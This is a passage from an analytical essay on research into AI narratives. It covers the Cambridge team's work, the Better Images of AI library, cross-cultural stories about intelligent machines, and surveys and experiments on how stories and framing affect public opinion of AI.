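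"A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories," one scholar said. The stories the scholars most wanted are the ones audiences are least likely to choose. The Cambridge team had seen some promise in everyday subjects, since great art often draws on ordinary life. It also suggested a less demanding approach, which is for researchers to get people's attention with a famous film and then explain what is wrong with it.

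The list of missing stories also reflects who was asked and when. Many of the suggestions are about AI's benefits, which is unsurprising from people who study or build it. Almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and one said that no existing system could do anything like what most humans can do. That was in 2020, and AI has since advanced so far that their view of which stories are unrealistic is out of date, though their complaint that stories neglect everyday uses doesn't depend on that view.

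### Better Images of AI

Stock pictures are easier to change than Hollywood films. In December 2021 a group of organisations opened Better Images of AI, a free online library of alternative pictures. infoDOCKET's *New resource better images of AI launches a free stock image library* (2021) reports that the non-profit We and AI coordinated it, the BBC's research department helped with research and art, and CFI was the academic partner. The founding supporters included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

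Better Images of AI (2023) objects to pictures of sentient robots because they hide the responsibility of the technology's developers and suggest robots where there are none. Hermann had made a similar complaint about taking films literally. The first pictures in the library instead illustrated techniques such as computer vision, or the "click workers" who label data for machine learning. Later, the European consortium AI4Media commissioned three artists and held an open call, which produced 14 images about human labour, power and the extraction of resources. These pictures also convey a message, so they suit an article about working conditions in the AI industry but would be an odd choice for one about a system that acts without supervision.

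CFI's main contribution was a research project under Dihal, publicly funded from 2022. According to UKRI's *Better Images of AI*, the project held four roundtables on why people choose the pictures they do and four workshops to test the 26 images then in the library. The results went into a guide for artists and editors, published in January 2023. The library grew to 36 images during the project and gained another 30 that November.

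This advice was also meant for academics. In LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), Chubb and Raziye Buse Çetin pointed to the humanoid robots in university hallways on open days and the pictures on researchers' blogs. Cave and Dihal had found white robots even on the covers of books that criticise AI.

According to UKRI, *Time*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post* regularly used the library's images. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, replaced a human-like picture of AI after reading the guide, and DeepMind started a similar image project. According to the record, a Google News search for "better images of AI" in March 2024 returned 261,000 results, all displaying at least one of the library's images. Nobody could have checked them all by hand, and the same number appears elsewhere in the record as an estimate of total uses. Search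 engines' totals are rough, and there is no matching figure for robot pictures. People clearly used the library's images, but the search total doesn't show whether those images replaced many Terminator-style pictures.

Some of the evidence of changed behaviour is thin too. A contact at the House of Lords said that the guide had stayed on their desk. They also said that a colleague in communications would have found it helpful for an animation about autonomous weapons, but it arrived too late. The project team took this as a strong sign that the colleague would act differently next time.

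These results all concern the people who choose pictures. UKRI's record doesn't show whether the pictures changed what readers believe. To find out, researchers could give people the same article with randomly assigned pictures, then ask them what AI is and who is responsible for what it does. They would need to ask again some weeks later, because a single picture may have little effect compared with years of films.

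At the Manchester Science Festival in 2022, the BBC's researchers asked children to draw what AI looked like to them, and kept more than a hundred of the drawings. Repeating the exercise would show whether children still draw robots, but many children will have used a chatbot by now, which may have changed their drawings more than any stock picture could.

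## How other cultures imagine intelligent machines

The first AI Narratives project covered only stories in English, although people everywhere were starting to use AI. In Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal explained the reason for the second project, Global AI Narratives. Hollywood films reach other countries along with Western technology, but people there already have their own ideas about intelligent machines, which may be much older. Dihal expected this to cause misunderstandings and wanted to find out what those ideas were.

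### The workshops

The ten planned workshops were to last one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America. CFI wanted to bring together science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers, writers and anthropologists. Each workshop was to lead to a report for policymakers and the media, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and the whole project to an academic book. The records of CFI and its partners show the following events:

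- Singapore, 7 September 2018: Nanyang Technological University's *AI Narratives in Singapore* (2018) lists an afternoon of talks by AI researchers, humanities scholars and a novelist.
- Tokyo, 12 September 2018: Waseda University was the host, and the programme had sessions on Britain, Japan and South Korea.
- St Petersburg, September 2019: Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives Russia* announced a public lecture with a local partner, Teplitsa of Social Technologies.
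- Cairo, 13 October 2019: The American University in Cairo hosted the workshop for the Middle East and North Africa.
- China, 18 August and 17 November 2020: CFI held both events online with the Berggruen Institute's centre at Peking University, and planned a third for January 2021.
- Central and Eastern Europe, from 12 November 2020: Charles University in Prague was the partner for three online workshops. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Communism* gives 7 May 2021 as the date of the last.
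- Sub-Saharan Africa, from December 2020: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (2020) planned three online sessions with South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council.
- India, 11 and 12 March 2021: Ahmedabad University's *Global AI Narratives India* sets out four online panels, one of them on the country's biometric identity system.

The team later spoke of eleven workshops, though the total depends on how one counts the online series. Its 2018 slides for recruiting partners also included a South American workshop planned for that winter, but it does not appear in any of these records.

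Almost everyone at these events spoke as an expert, so the reports are better evidence of how scholars and writers interpret a culture than of what its people think. A later series led by the Technical University of Munich invited ordinary citizens instead, and Tokyo College's *Event Report* (2024) describes the series' August 2024 meeting in Tokyo.

### Cairo: imported stories

The fullest report came from the Cairo workshop. In *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines*, Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues (2021) combined what participants said with a review of research on the region. They found that the region imports most of its stories about AI. Viewers watch *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*, and Arabic television has shown Japanese cartoons such as *Grendizer*, while local productions have much less money. Relying on imported stories adds to what the team called the "technology desert",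 the mistaken idea that the region has no technology or ideas of its own. They traced this idea to colonial history and thought that people in the region had partly come to believe it.

The local tradition is very old. In one tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a brass horseman directs travellers to the City of Brass, and three brothers in medieval Baghdad described how to build nearly a hundred automata. Modern writers often borrow from Hollywood and change the politics. The Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End") follows a cyborg in the year 2120 and draws heavily on *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. In its future, the United States has broken up and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem.

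Religion hardly came up at the workshop. The only explicit question about Islam was whether a driverless car could comply with Sharia, and nobody answered it. Participants were more concerned about inequality, for example that immigrant taxi drivers in Dubai could lose their work to autonomous cars. They also discussed gender. An Egyptian comedy sketch from the 1980s features Ruby, an obedient female robot who does the housework, while engineers in the United Arab Emirates modelled a "male" robot on the philosopher Ibn Sina.

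Dihal and her co-authors concluded that narratives have a significant influence on AI in the region, but a "less explicit" one than in English-speaking countries. They recommended looking for this influence in start-ups and online communities as well as in novels and films, which makes the claim harder to test. One of their examples is Halan, an Egyptian app for ordering motorised rickshaws. The app may express a local vision of the future, or it may simply be a good business in a country where rickshaws are common.

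They also wrote that *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* had shaped perceptions of AI, as the first project had shown, and that these visions had shaped the use of AI worldwide. The 2018 report did not establish either claim.

### China: old suspicions and new rebels

At the first Chinese workshop, the historian Zhang Baichun described a case that counts against the project's central claim. He said that Confucian, Daoist and Mohist thinkers distrusted new machines. The philosopher Zhuangzi objected even to a device for drawing water from a well, because he thought that clever machines went with a scheming mind. Zhang pointed out that people nonetheless kept inventing things in one dynasty after another, which would be surprising if influential teachings decided what a society does with technology. The Berggruen Institute's report on the event quotes no counterexample to his argument.

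Gai Fei, a specialist in Chinese philosophy, argued that old beliefs still affect how people feel about AI. In Greek myth and the monotheistic religions, gods rank above humans. In Daoism, humans can become deities, and Chinese spirits often mix with people and may reward those who treat them well. Someone who grew up with these stories might find a superhuman machine less of a rival. According to the institute's summary, Chinese tradition seems to differ from the Western picture of AI as a slave.

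The second workshop, on science fiction, casts doubt on this conclusion. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the scholar Wu Yan said that Chinese stories from before the reforms of the late 1970s mostly depicted intelligent machines as obedient servants. Later generations worried about machines that hide their intentions or rebel. In the film *The Wandering Earth*, a computer calculates that it should abandon the people on Earth. All of this would fit easily into Cave and Dihal's scheme for Western stories.

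The novelist Chen Qiufan's explanation was that a whole generation of Chinese authors had begun by imitating Western ones. Two other novelists, Xia Jia and Baoshu, also commented. Xia denied that there was any essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences to how China had modernised, while Baoshu saw more local character in stories about lineage and filial piety. De Seta finds similar foreign connections among the people who promote Chinese AI. Kai-Fu Lee, for example, came from Taipei, took a doctorate in the United States and worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google.

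### Prague and sub-Saharan Africa

Europe has its own tradition of artificial helpers. Periculum's *An Epoch of Golem-making* reports on the first workshop with Charles University, on the Golem of Prague. In the legend, Rabbi Judah Loew makes a clay creature to defend the city's Jews. The Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead brings it to life, and erasing one letter turns the word into "death" and stops it. Veronika Ambros, a professor of comparative literature, said that the Golem has been a protector to Jews and a threat to people outside the community. The same story can therefore give hope to one group and frighten another in the same city, which a comparison of whole cultures would miss.

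The African discussions were more about policy than fiction. In *African narratives in the future of Artificial Intelligence* (Teagle, 2021), the researcher Chenai Chair observes that people across Africa tend to present AI as a solution to the continent's problems, and warns against accepting it uncritically. The philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem suggested that ubuntu, an ethical tradition that stresses community, could unify a global AI narrative. Her proposal for how people should think about AI doesn't show how many Africans already think this way. *Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa* argues that the worldwide discussion often leaves out African narratives.

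### *Imagining AI*

The project produced the book *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), which has 25 chapters. The first two are an introduction and a comparison of what "AI" means in different cultures. The rest are grouped by region, with six on Europe, six on the Americas and the Pacific, four on Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and seven on East Asia. Zhang, Wu and the Cairo team all contributed.

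China has four chapters, as many as Africa, the Middle East and South Asia combined. Latin America has three, despite the missing workshop. In one of them, Edward King discusses Brazilian Afrofuturism, which imagines Black futures through science fiction and art, as a form of resistance to racism in algorithms.

Bing Song, who directed the Berggruen Institute's China centre, argues in another chapter that Chinese thinkers have been less alarmed than Western ones about AI overtaking humans because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism never put humans above everything else. These traditions see people as part of a larger whole and treat constant change as normal, so an intelligent machine is one more kind of being to live with. This may well explain a difference in attitude among philosophers, but it is less convincing as an account of China in general, where prominent computer scientists such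 as Andrew Yao have also warned of catastrophic risks from AI. If Zhang is right about the ancient inventors, philosophers' attitudes are also a poor guide to what engineers build.

In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa", a chapter that hardly deals with fiction, Abeba Birhane argues that large Western technology companies are repeating colonialism, using software that is supposed to solve social problems where colonial governments used force. African countries then come to depend on foreign systems that suit them badly, and local products lose out.

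The important story here is a sales pitch in which technology comes to the rescue. It may be a better example than any film of a narrative with real effects, because a company can tell it directly to the minister who signs the contract. But the company's money and market power might have won it the contract anyway.

### The Terminator and Doraemon

Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that the greatest difference between cultures was in Japan, where stories about AI are much more positive. The examples were Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who has been helping a hapless boy in Japanese comics and cartoons since 1969, and Astro Boy, a robot child whom Dihal called "very much the opposite of the Terminator". Dihal also thought that these stories make people in Japan worry less about machines taking jobs and help them accept robots in care for the elderly.

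The team had at least asked the British public which films they knew, but its evidence about Japan came mainly from experts at the Tokyo workshop. Kasahara, a computer scientist at Waseda University, told the workshop that robots in Japan are friends who live with people and help them. Yet his own summary of *Astro Boy* is much darker. A scientist builds the robot to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus because he doesn't grow. Astro Boy has to fight evil robots, and in one version he dies helping humans.

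The examples also exaggerate the contrast, because they compare *Doraemon*, a children's series, with a film that is not for children, *The Terminator*. Western children also grow up with friendly robots such as R2-D2, one of the best-known fictional AIs in the German survey that Hermann cited. *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a Japanese film for adults, is about police hunting a dangerous hacker that turns out to be a program and insists it is alive. A fairer test would compare each country's most popular works for the same age group and classify them all by the same rules.

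Researchers have also questioned whether the Japanese are especially fond of robots. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. They asked the staff for their opinions and also gave them implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people pair one idea with another and so may detect attitudes that people don't report. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans and weapons more strongly with robots. MacDorman and his colleagues thought that factors such as economic structure and government policy explained Japan's use of robots better than attitudes did. University staff are not typical of either country, but if the whole of Japan loved robots, the Japanese staff should have shown some sign of it.

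The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying out robots, a setting where Dihal expected friendly stories to help. His *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes how the machines made extra work for the staff, who eventually stopped using them. Wright and Daniel White spoke at a Tokyo workshop covered in the German Institute for Japanese Studies' *Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation* (2024). White and Hirofumi Katsuno wrote a chapter of *Imagining AI* about engineers who try to build robots with "heart", and about the politics of presenting this as a Japanese alternative to Western AI.

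People can have practical reasons for repeating that contrast. A robotics department, for example, benefits if people believe the country has always loved robots. In the speech, Kasahara went straight from Astro Boy to the humanoid robots Waseda had been building since the 1970s, and assured the audience that all of them were safe.

Another, simpler explanation for Japanese optimism about AI and work is a shortage of workers. The RSA's *Work and AI perspectives from Japan* (2017) describes both a "refreshing optimism" in Tokyo that AI would complement people instead of destroying jobs and a falling birth rate. When employers can't find enough workers, a machine that does somebody's job is less of a threat. Dihal also mentioned Japan's ageing population, and contrasted Japan with India, where technological unemployment is a more pressing issue.

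### Excitement and worry in international polls

Attitudes toward AI do differ between regions. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) found a less consistent regional pattern across 25 countries. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with about half of Americans and Italians. But the share was also close to half in Brazil, despite the excitement Ipsos found in Latin America.

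Ipsos and Pew ask different questions of different people. Ipsos has usually asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can report both, while Pew asks which is stronger. Ipsos also polls online, and it has cautioned that its samples in countries such as Brazil and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and such people may have more to gain from AI.

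South Korea's result fits poorly with the Doraemon explanation. Dihal thought Koreans shared Japan's relaxed attitude "to a lesser extent", but in Pew's survey Koreans were less worried than the Japanese. However, Dihal was talking about robots and jobs, while Pew asked about AI in general.

Even if the countries with the friendliest stories also had the friendliest attitudes, the stories might not be the cause. Studios in a country that already likes machines will probably make films about likeable machines. Something else could also produce both. People whose living standards rose quickly as new technology arrived have good reason to expect more of the same. Trust in government may also matter. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 22% of Greeks, who were among the most worried. Countries also differ in their populations' age, job security and experience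 with AI. In *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, one speaker at a Japanese discussion speculated that experience with chatbots was already changing attitudes around the world. A comparison of 32 countries, many of them neighbours with a lot in common, is too small to separate all these explanations.

Audiences in Mexico and Egypt also watch Hollywood films, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) earned more in China than in the United States. This is another problem for the idea that these films make the West nervous. The Cambridge researchers could reply that local stories weaken the effect, so that a viewer who grew up with Doraemon is less frightened by the Terminator. To test this, researchers would need to know what each person has watched as well as where they live.

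## What surveys and experiments say about stories and public opinion

Surveys and experiments within one country are more likely than international polls to isolate the effect of stories. The Cambridge researchers ran one such survey, *Scary Robots*, and other groups have since tested more directly whether words, pictures and warnings change what people think of AI.

### What *Scary Robots* asked and found

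Cave and Dihal ran the survey with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. The 1,078 respondents came from an online panel that the market research company GfK managed for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI got further questions, so most of the later percentages should come from about 900 people, though the paper doesn't give the exact number.

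The researchers first asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42% described AI as computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which was better than the researchers had expected. Another 7.7% expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, often in a single word such as "creepy".

Robots came up in 156 answers. According to the paper's abstract, 25% of respondents "thought it meant robots". That is too strong, because the 25% is a share of only the people who wrote a description, and someone can mention robots without believing that all AI is robotic.

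Next, the researchers gave everyone a short definition of AI and showed them eight statements in random order, one for each hope and fear in the four dichotomies. They asked people whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true. The last two questions used a scale from 1 to 10. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, while "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

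| AI might... | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obsolescence:** make us "over reliant on machines" and replace humans in "jobs, relationships and socialising" | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| **Ease:** "make our day-to-day lives easier" by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| **Uprising:** "enable computers to become more powerful than us" | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
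| **Dominance:** "help strengthen our military power" with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| **Alienation:** "cater to all our desires so well" that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| **Immortality:** revolutionise medicine "so that we could live forever" | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| **Gratification:** "become the perfect friend", always ready to listen and to satisfy our desires | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
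| **Inhumanity:** "enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human" | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Concern was more common than excitement for six of the eight narratives, including two of the hopes (dominance and gratification). For immortality, excitement led by only four points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Many people were neither clearly excited nor clearly concerned, including 58% even for ease, the most popular idea.

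Some of the paper's other claims don't fit its numbers well. Cave and his co-authors wrote that most respondents thought four of the statements were likely to come true, but the share who thought so was below 50% for each of the four. They also reported an average excitement score of 7 out of 10 for immortality, which is barely possible when 21% of respondents chose 3 or lower and only 25% chose 8 or higher.

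The researchers saw some support for their pairs of hopes and fears. People disliked even the pleasant-sounding "perfect friend", as if they had noticed the threat behind it. This is a reasonable reading. The researchers also pointed out that about as many people had heard of each hope as of the fear paired with it, such as ease (53%) and obsolescence (55%). This argument is weaker, because the figures for alienation (20%) and immortality (19%) are even closer, and those two belong to different pairs.

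In response to the last questions, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some of them felt too old or thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. About 30% said they lacked the expertise, and a similar share said nobody wanted their opinion, including one who wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

### How the wording affected the answers

The researchers mistakenly let two of the statements overlap. They meant obsolescence to be about jobs and alienation to be about relationships, but the obsolescence statement covers both. Both statements drew the same level of concern, 51%, and it is unclear from the survey whether people feared losing their jobs or their relationships.

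Some statements are also more extreme than others. Cave and his co-authors acknowledged that four of them describe a drastic outcome, such as living forever, while the ease and dominance statements require only that things get a bit easier or weapons a bit smarter. More people thought the modest statements likely, so the ranking partly reflects how the researchers phrased each idea. The uprising statement doesn't mention an uprising, so someone could agree that computers will become "more powerful than us" while thinking of calculation speed.

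In *Minding the gap(s)*, Sartori and Bocca (2022) put their own versions of the eight statements to students and staff at the University of Bologna. They received 5,391 responses, mostly from people under 30, and say the sample does not represent Italy. They counted everyone as either concerned or excited, with no middle group, so their levels of concern are much higher than the British ones. As in the British survey, alienation worried the most people (97% of women and 91% of men) and a life free of routine chores worried the fewest (25% and 21%).

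The answers about likelihood differed a lot from those in the British survey. Sartori and Bocca asked whether AI could become "our friend", without the word "perfect", and about two-thirds of respondents thought this likely within 15 years. In the British survey, only 18% had thought the perfect friend likely. Sartori and Bocca also made the uprising statement stronger, with computers so autonomous that they no longer need human control. Only 29% of women and 18% of men thought that likely. British respondents had rated uprising as more likely than gratification, while those in Bologna rated it as far less likely. The two groups also differed in age, country and education, but both changes are in the direction one would expect from the wording.

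People with a degree in computing were only modestly less worried about an AI uprising (83%) than those with no computing training (88%). Sartori and Bocca partly blamed Hollywood for what they called "AI anxiety", but hadn't asked respondents what they watched.

### Many people worried about ideas they had not heard of

The British survey had no questions about films or newspapers either. Someone who fears alienation may have got the idea from the film *Her*, from seeing a teenager absorbed in a phone, or from the survey's own statement a few seconds earlier.

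The results include some evidence against a simple effect of stories. Only 20% of respondents had heard of the alienation idea, yet 51% were concerned about it, so at least 31% were worried about something they didn't remember hearing of. For inhumanity, the same subtraction gives at least 25%. People do forget where they picked up an idea, so this doesn't rule out an influence from fiction. But it does show that people can come up with a worry on the spot, without drawing on a familiar story. For uprising, the idea most closely associated with films, 44% had heard of it and 45% were concerned, which is consistent with almost any relationship between hearing of the idea and worrying about it.

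Cave and his co-authors didn't report whether concern differed between people who had heard of an idea and people who hadn't, which would have been useful to know. In the one comparison of this kind that they did report, feeling that one has no influence over AI was unrelated to which of the ideas people had heard.

Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, and all the works they named were films or television series. Spielberg's *A.I.* came up six times, perhaps because of its title, and *The Terminator* twice. The researchers rightly thought there were too few mentions to draw conclusions from. Respondents also had little reason to talk about films, because the question was about what AI is.

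Among people with higher incomes and more qualifications, 47.1% had heard of the uprising idea, compared with 38.7% of the rest. This class difference also surprised the researchers, because tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator. The rest had also heard less about ease, so they may have come across less discussion of AI of any kind.

A later British survey suggests that the group that knew the uprising story better is less hostile to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if the story made people hostile. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 about eight specific uses of AI. People on lower incomes were consistently more likely to think that the concerns outweighed the benefits, even after allowing for other characteristics. Direct experience of how institutions treat poorer people could explain this better than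 films do, although the two surveys are nearly six years apart and group people differently.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues held focus groups and an online survey in the United States for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They found a significant relationship between what people believed about AI in entertainment and what they believed about real AI. This could be because films shape beliefs or because people judge films by what they already believe. In *AI narratives in fiction and media* (2025), Appio, Platania and colleagues compared themes from a science fiction database with those in world news. They concluded that fiction both informs and reflects public hopes and concerns. Similar themes can't show how much fiction does of each, because fiction and news can influence each other.

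### Experiments with frames and pictures

Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning what each participant sees. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) did this in a representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some participants read a sentence presenting AI as a form of social progress that could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", a frame the researchers called Pandora's box. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

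The researchers also varied whether participants saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly real robots or menacing film machines, or no pictures. The film machines were a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the computer network that runs the Terminators) and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly or banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4.

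People who read about progress scored 2.59 on average, and people who read a Pandora's box warning that AI could end humanity scored 2.41. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions. Neither group differed significantly from people who had read no extra sentence.

A single look at the pictures, including the Terminator, had no clear effect on support for AI by itself either. Combined with the sentences, the pictures had a small effect. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and Alexa next to the sentence about progress, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains next to the sentence about danger. That gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups.

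This result is somewhat reassuring about the tabloids' choice of pictures, but the experiment didn't test films. Bingaman and colleagues showed people still images for a moment and measured their opinions immediately. A film lasts two hours, makes viewers care about a character and may stay with them for years. Most American adults also probably knew of the Terminator long before March 2020. If the films had already affected them, one more picture would add little, and an experiment like this would miss the effect.

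### Longer texts and human-like language

Participants read much more in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. Half the participants read a version with human-like language, in which nobody fully understands how the models "think". The other half read a version that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test, leaving 815.

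The human-like wording made hardly any difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI and who is responsible when it does harm. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can give evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

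This is relevant to the Cambridge team's worry about embodiment, because picturing AI as a human-like robot is a stronger version of describing it in human terms. Hou and colleagues tested only words, in a single session, so pictures or years of exposure could still matter. But their results are some evidence that verbs like "think" don't noticeably mislead the public.

A further 97 of the 815 participants read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, and the evidence for the second was strong, at about 37. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The evidence favoured little or no change in views on whether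 AI would replace human workers, and it was inconclusive for views on loss of control, a fear in many AI films.

The researchers included this packet mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind. They compared the same people before and after reading, without a matching group that read nothing. The questions about safety testing differed between the two rounds, which could explain some of the change in those answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more convincing. Even so, people who have just read several pages of warnings can easily guess which answer the researchers expect.

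The packet counts as an AI narrative in the Cambridge team's broad sense, so it is fair evidence that some narratives change opinion for at least a few minutes. It can't show that a robot film does the same, because viewers know a film is fiction, while the articles presented their warnings as true.

### Telling people what a chatbot wants

The largest effects come from an experiment in which people used an AI system themselves. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 310 people spent about half an hour with a mental health chatbot. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each person to be told that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about them, or that it was manipulative. About half the participants talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The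 others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

The description strongly affected how people rated GPT-3. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who expected a caring chatbot gave it 5.13 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.59 from those who expected no motives and 3.81 from those who expected manipulation, according to the paper's supplementary data. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores works out at about 0.8 standard deviations, over four times the effect of the sentences in Bingaman's experiment. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice more highly, although the system was the same.

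According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants who were told the AI was caring believed it, but only 44% of those who were told it was manipulative did. If decades of stories about killer robots had primed the public to expect the worst, more people might have believed the manipulative description than the caring one.

With ELIZA, the description made almost no difference. All three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7, presumably because a program that keeps repeating itself is hard to trust. Expectations mattered more when the system was good enough to leave room for interpretation.

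MIT News also reported a feedback loop, in which people who believed the chatbot cared wrote more positively and got more positive replies. The evidence is stronger for a negative loop. Among people who used GPT-3, those who thought the chatbot was manipulative wrote more negatively as the conversation went on, and its replies followed the same trend. Those who thought it was caring showed no clear trend in their own messages. The researchers also grouped people by what they ended up believing, not by what they had been told, so a bad conversation could have caused people to think the chatbot was manipulative.

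Pataranutaporn and colleagues have the best evidence here that beliefs affect how people treat AI. The Cambridge argument relies on this link to get from perception to trust and adoption. But in their study, a researcher described one particular product to people just before they used it, which is closer to giving them a medicine label than showing them a film.

### What people take from science fiction

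For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and separately asked what they really expected to happen.

Fifty of the 60 people interviewed brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them mentioned it anyway. One student remarked, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." In *Scary Robots*, by contrast, 14 of 622 people mentioned fiction. The difference probably has a lot to do with the task, since people can describe AI in a text box without referring to a film, but will use whatever comes to mind when they have to invent a terrible future in front of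 an interviewer.

The students found it easy to describe terrible futures, such as wars against robots or dictatorships run by machines. Their good futures were vague or modest, often little more than a smart home and less washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of positive stories to borrow from. Another possible reason is that disasters are easier to describe than happiness on any subject, as the Cambridge team noted about utopias. The interviews didn't cover another technology for comparison, so they can't rule this out.

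Most of the students didn't expect the terrible futures to happen, at least not in that form. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it completely unrealistic, while the typical student thought it exaggerates a real problem. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so unfair. This evidence suggests that fiction influences what people can picture more than what they expect, and that a survey asking whether they have heard of an uprising mostly measures what they can picture.

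### Opinion now, and whether using AI matters more than fiction

When Cave and his co-authors ran their survey, few people had knowingly talked to a capable AI system. By late 2024, 61% of people in the UK had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT and 40% had used one, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. This familiarity had not made the public more relaxed about AI. The institute asked about eight uses of AI, six of which it had also asked about two years earlier. People had seen more benefit than concern in five of those six uses in the earlier survey, but in only three by late 2024. The share concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%, though only 18% had heard of this use.

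People mostly chose mundane worries: that professionals would rely too much on the technology, that it would make mistakes and that nobody would be able to explain its decisions. For facial recognition in policing, 54% of respondents worried about false accusations, compared with 66% of Black respondents. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%.

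American polls from autumn 2026 are about AI in general, and their respondents seem more alarmed. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view, including majorities in both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, covered in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between this figure and the 45% of Britons who were concerned about uprising in *Scary Robots* doesn't show that fear has soared, because the countries and questions differ and the British figure leaves out anyone with only mild concern.

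Some evidence suggests that people now draw their ideas about AI less from fiction and partly from using it. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed students in Budapest before and after ChatGPT's release. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience, and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Unlike the earlier group, they didn't assume that AI couldn't be creative. But the two groups were different students, and news coverage of AI had also changed.

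People who use AI tend to like it more. In a 2020 survey by the University of Delaware, 63% of people who used voice assistants supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't. But people who like technology are also more likely to buy it, so the gap may have existed before they used voice assistants. Concern about AI also increased in Britain as chatbots spread, which suggests that using AI doesn't generally reassure people. Stories don't explain that increase any better, since the famous robot films were decades old by then.

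Experience probably matters most when people judge products they can use. The experiment with GPT-3 and ELIZA suggests that what they have heard still affects them, because their expectations had more effect when the chatbot was more capable. Experience is less help in judging threats to human survival. A user can find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice, but has to rely on other people's accounts of whether a future system will escape human control. Some of those accounts come from film-makers and some from the scientists who build the systems, and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show which ones people relied on.

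## How fiction reaches the people who build AI

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers working in the UK about what they read for pleasure. *What AI researchers read* presents the results as a pilot study, together with evidence that others had already published.

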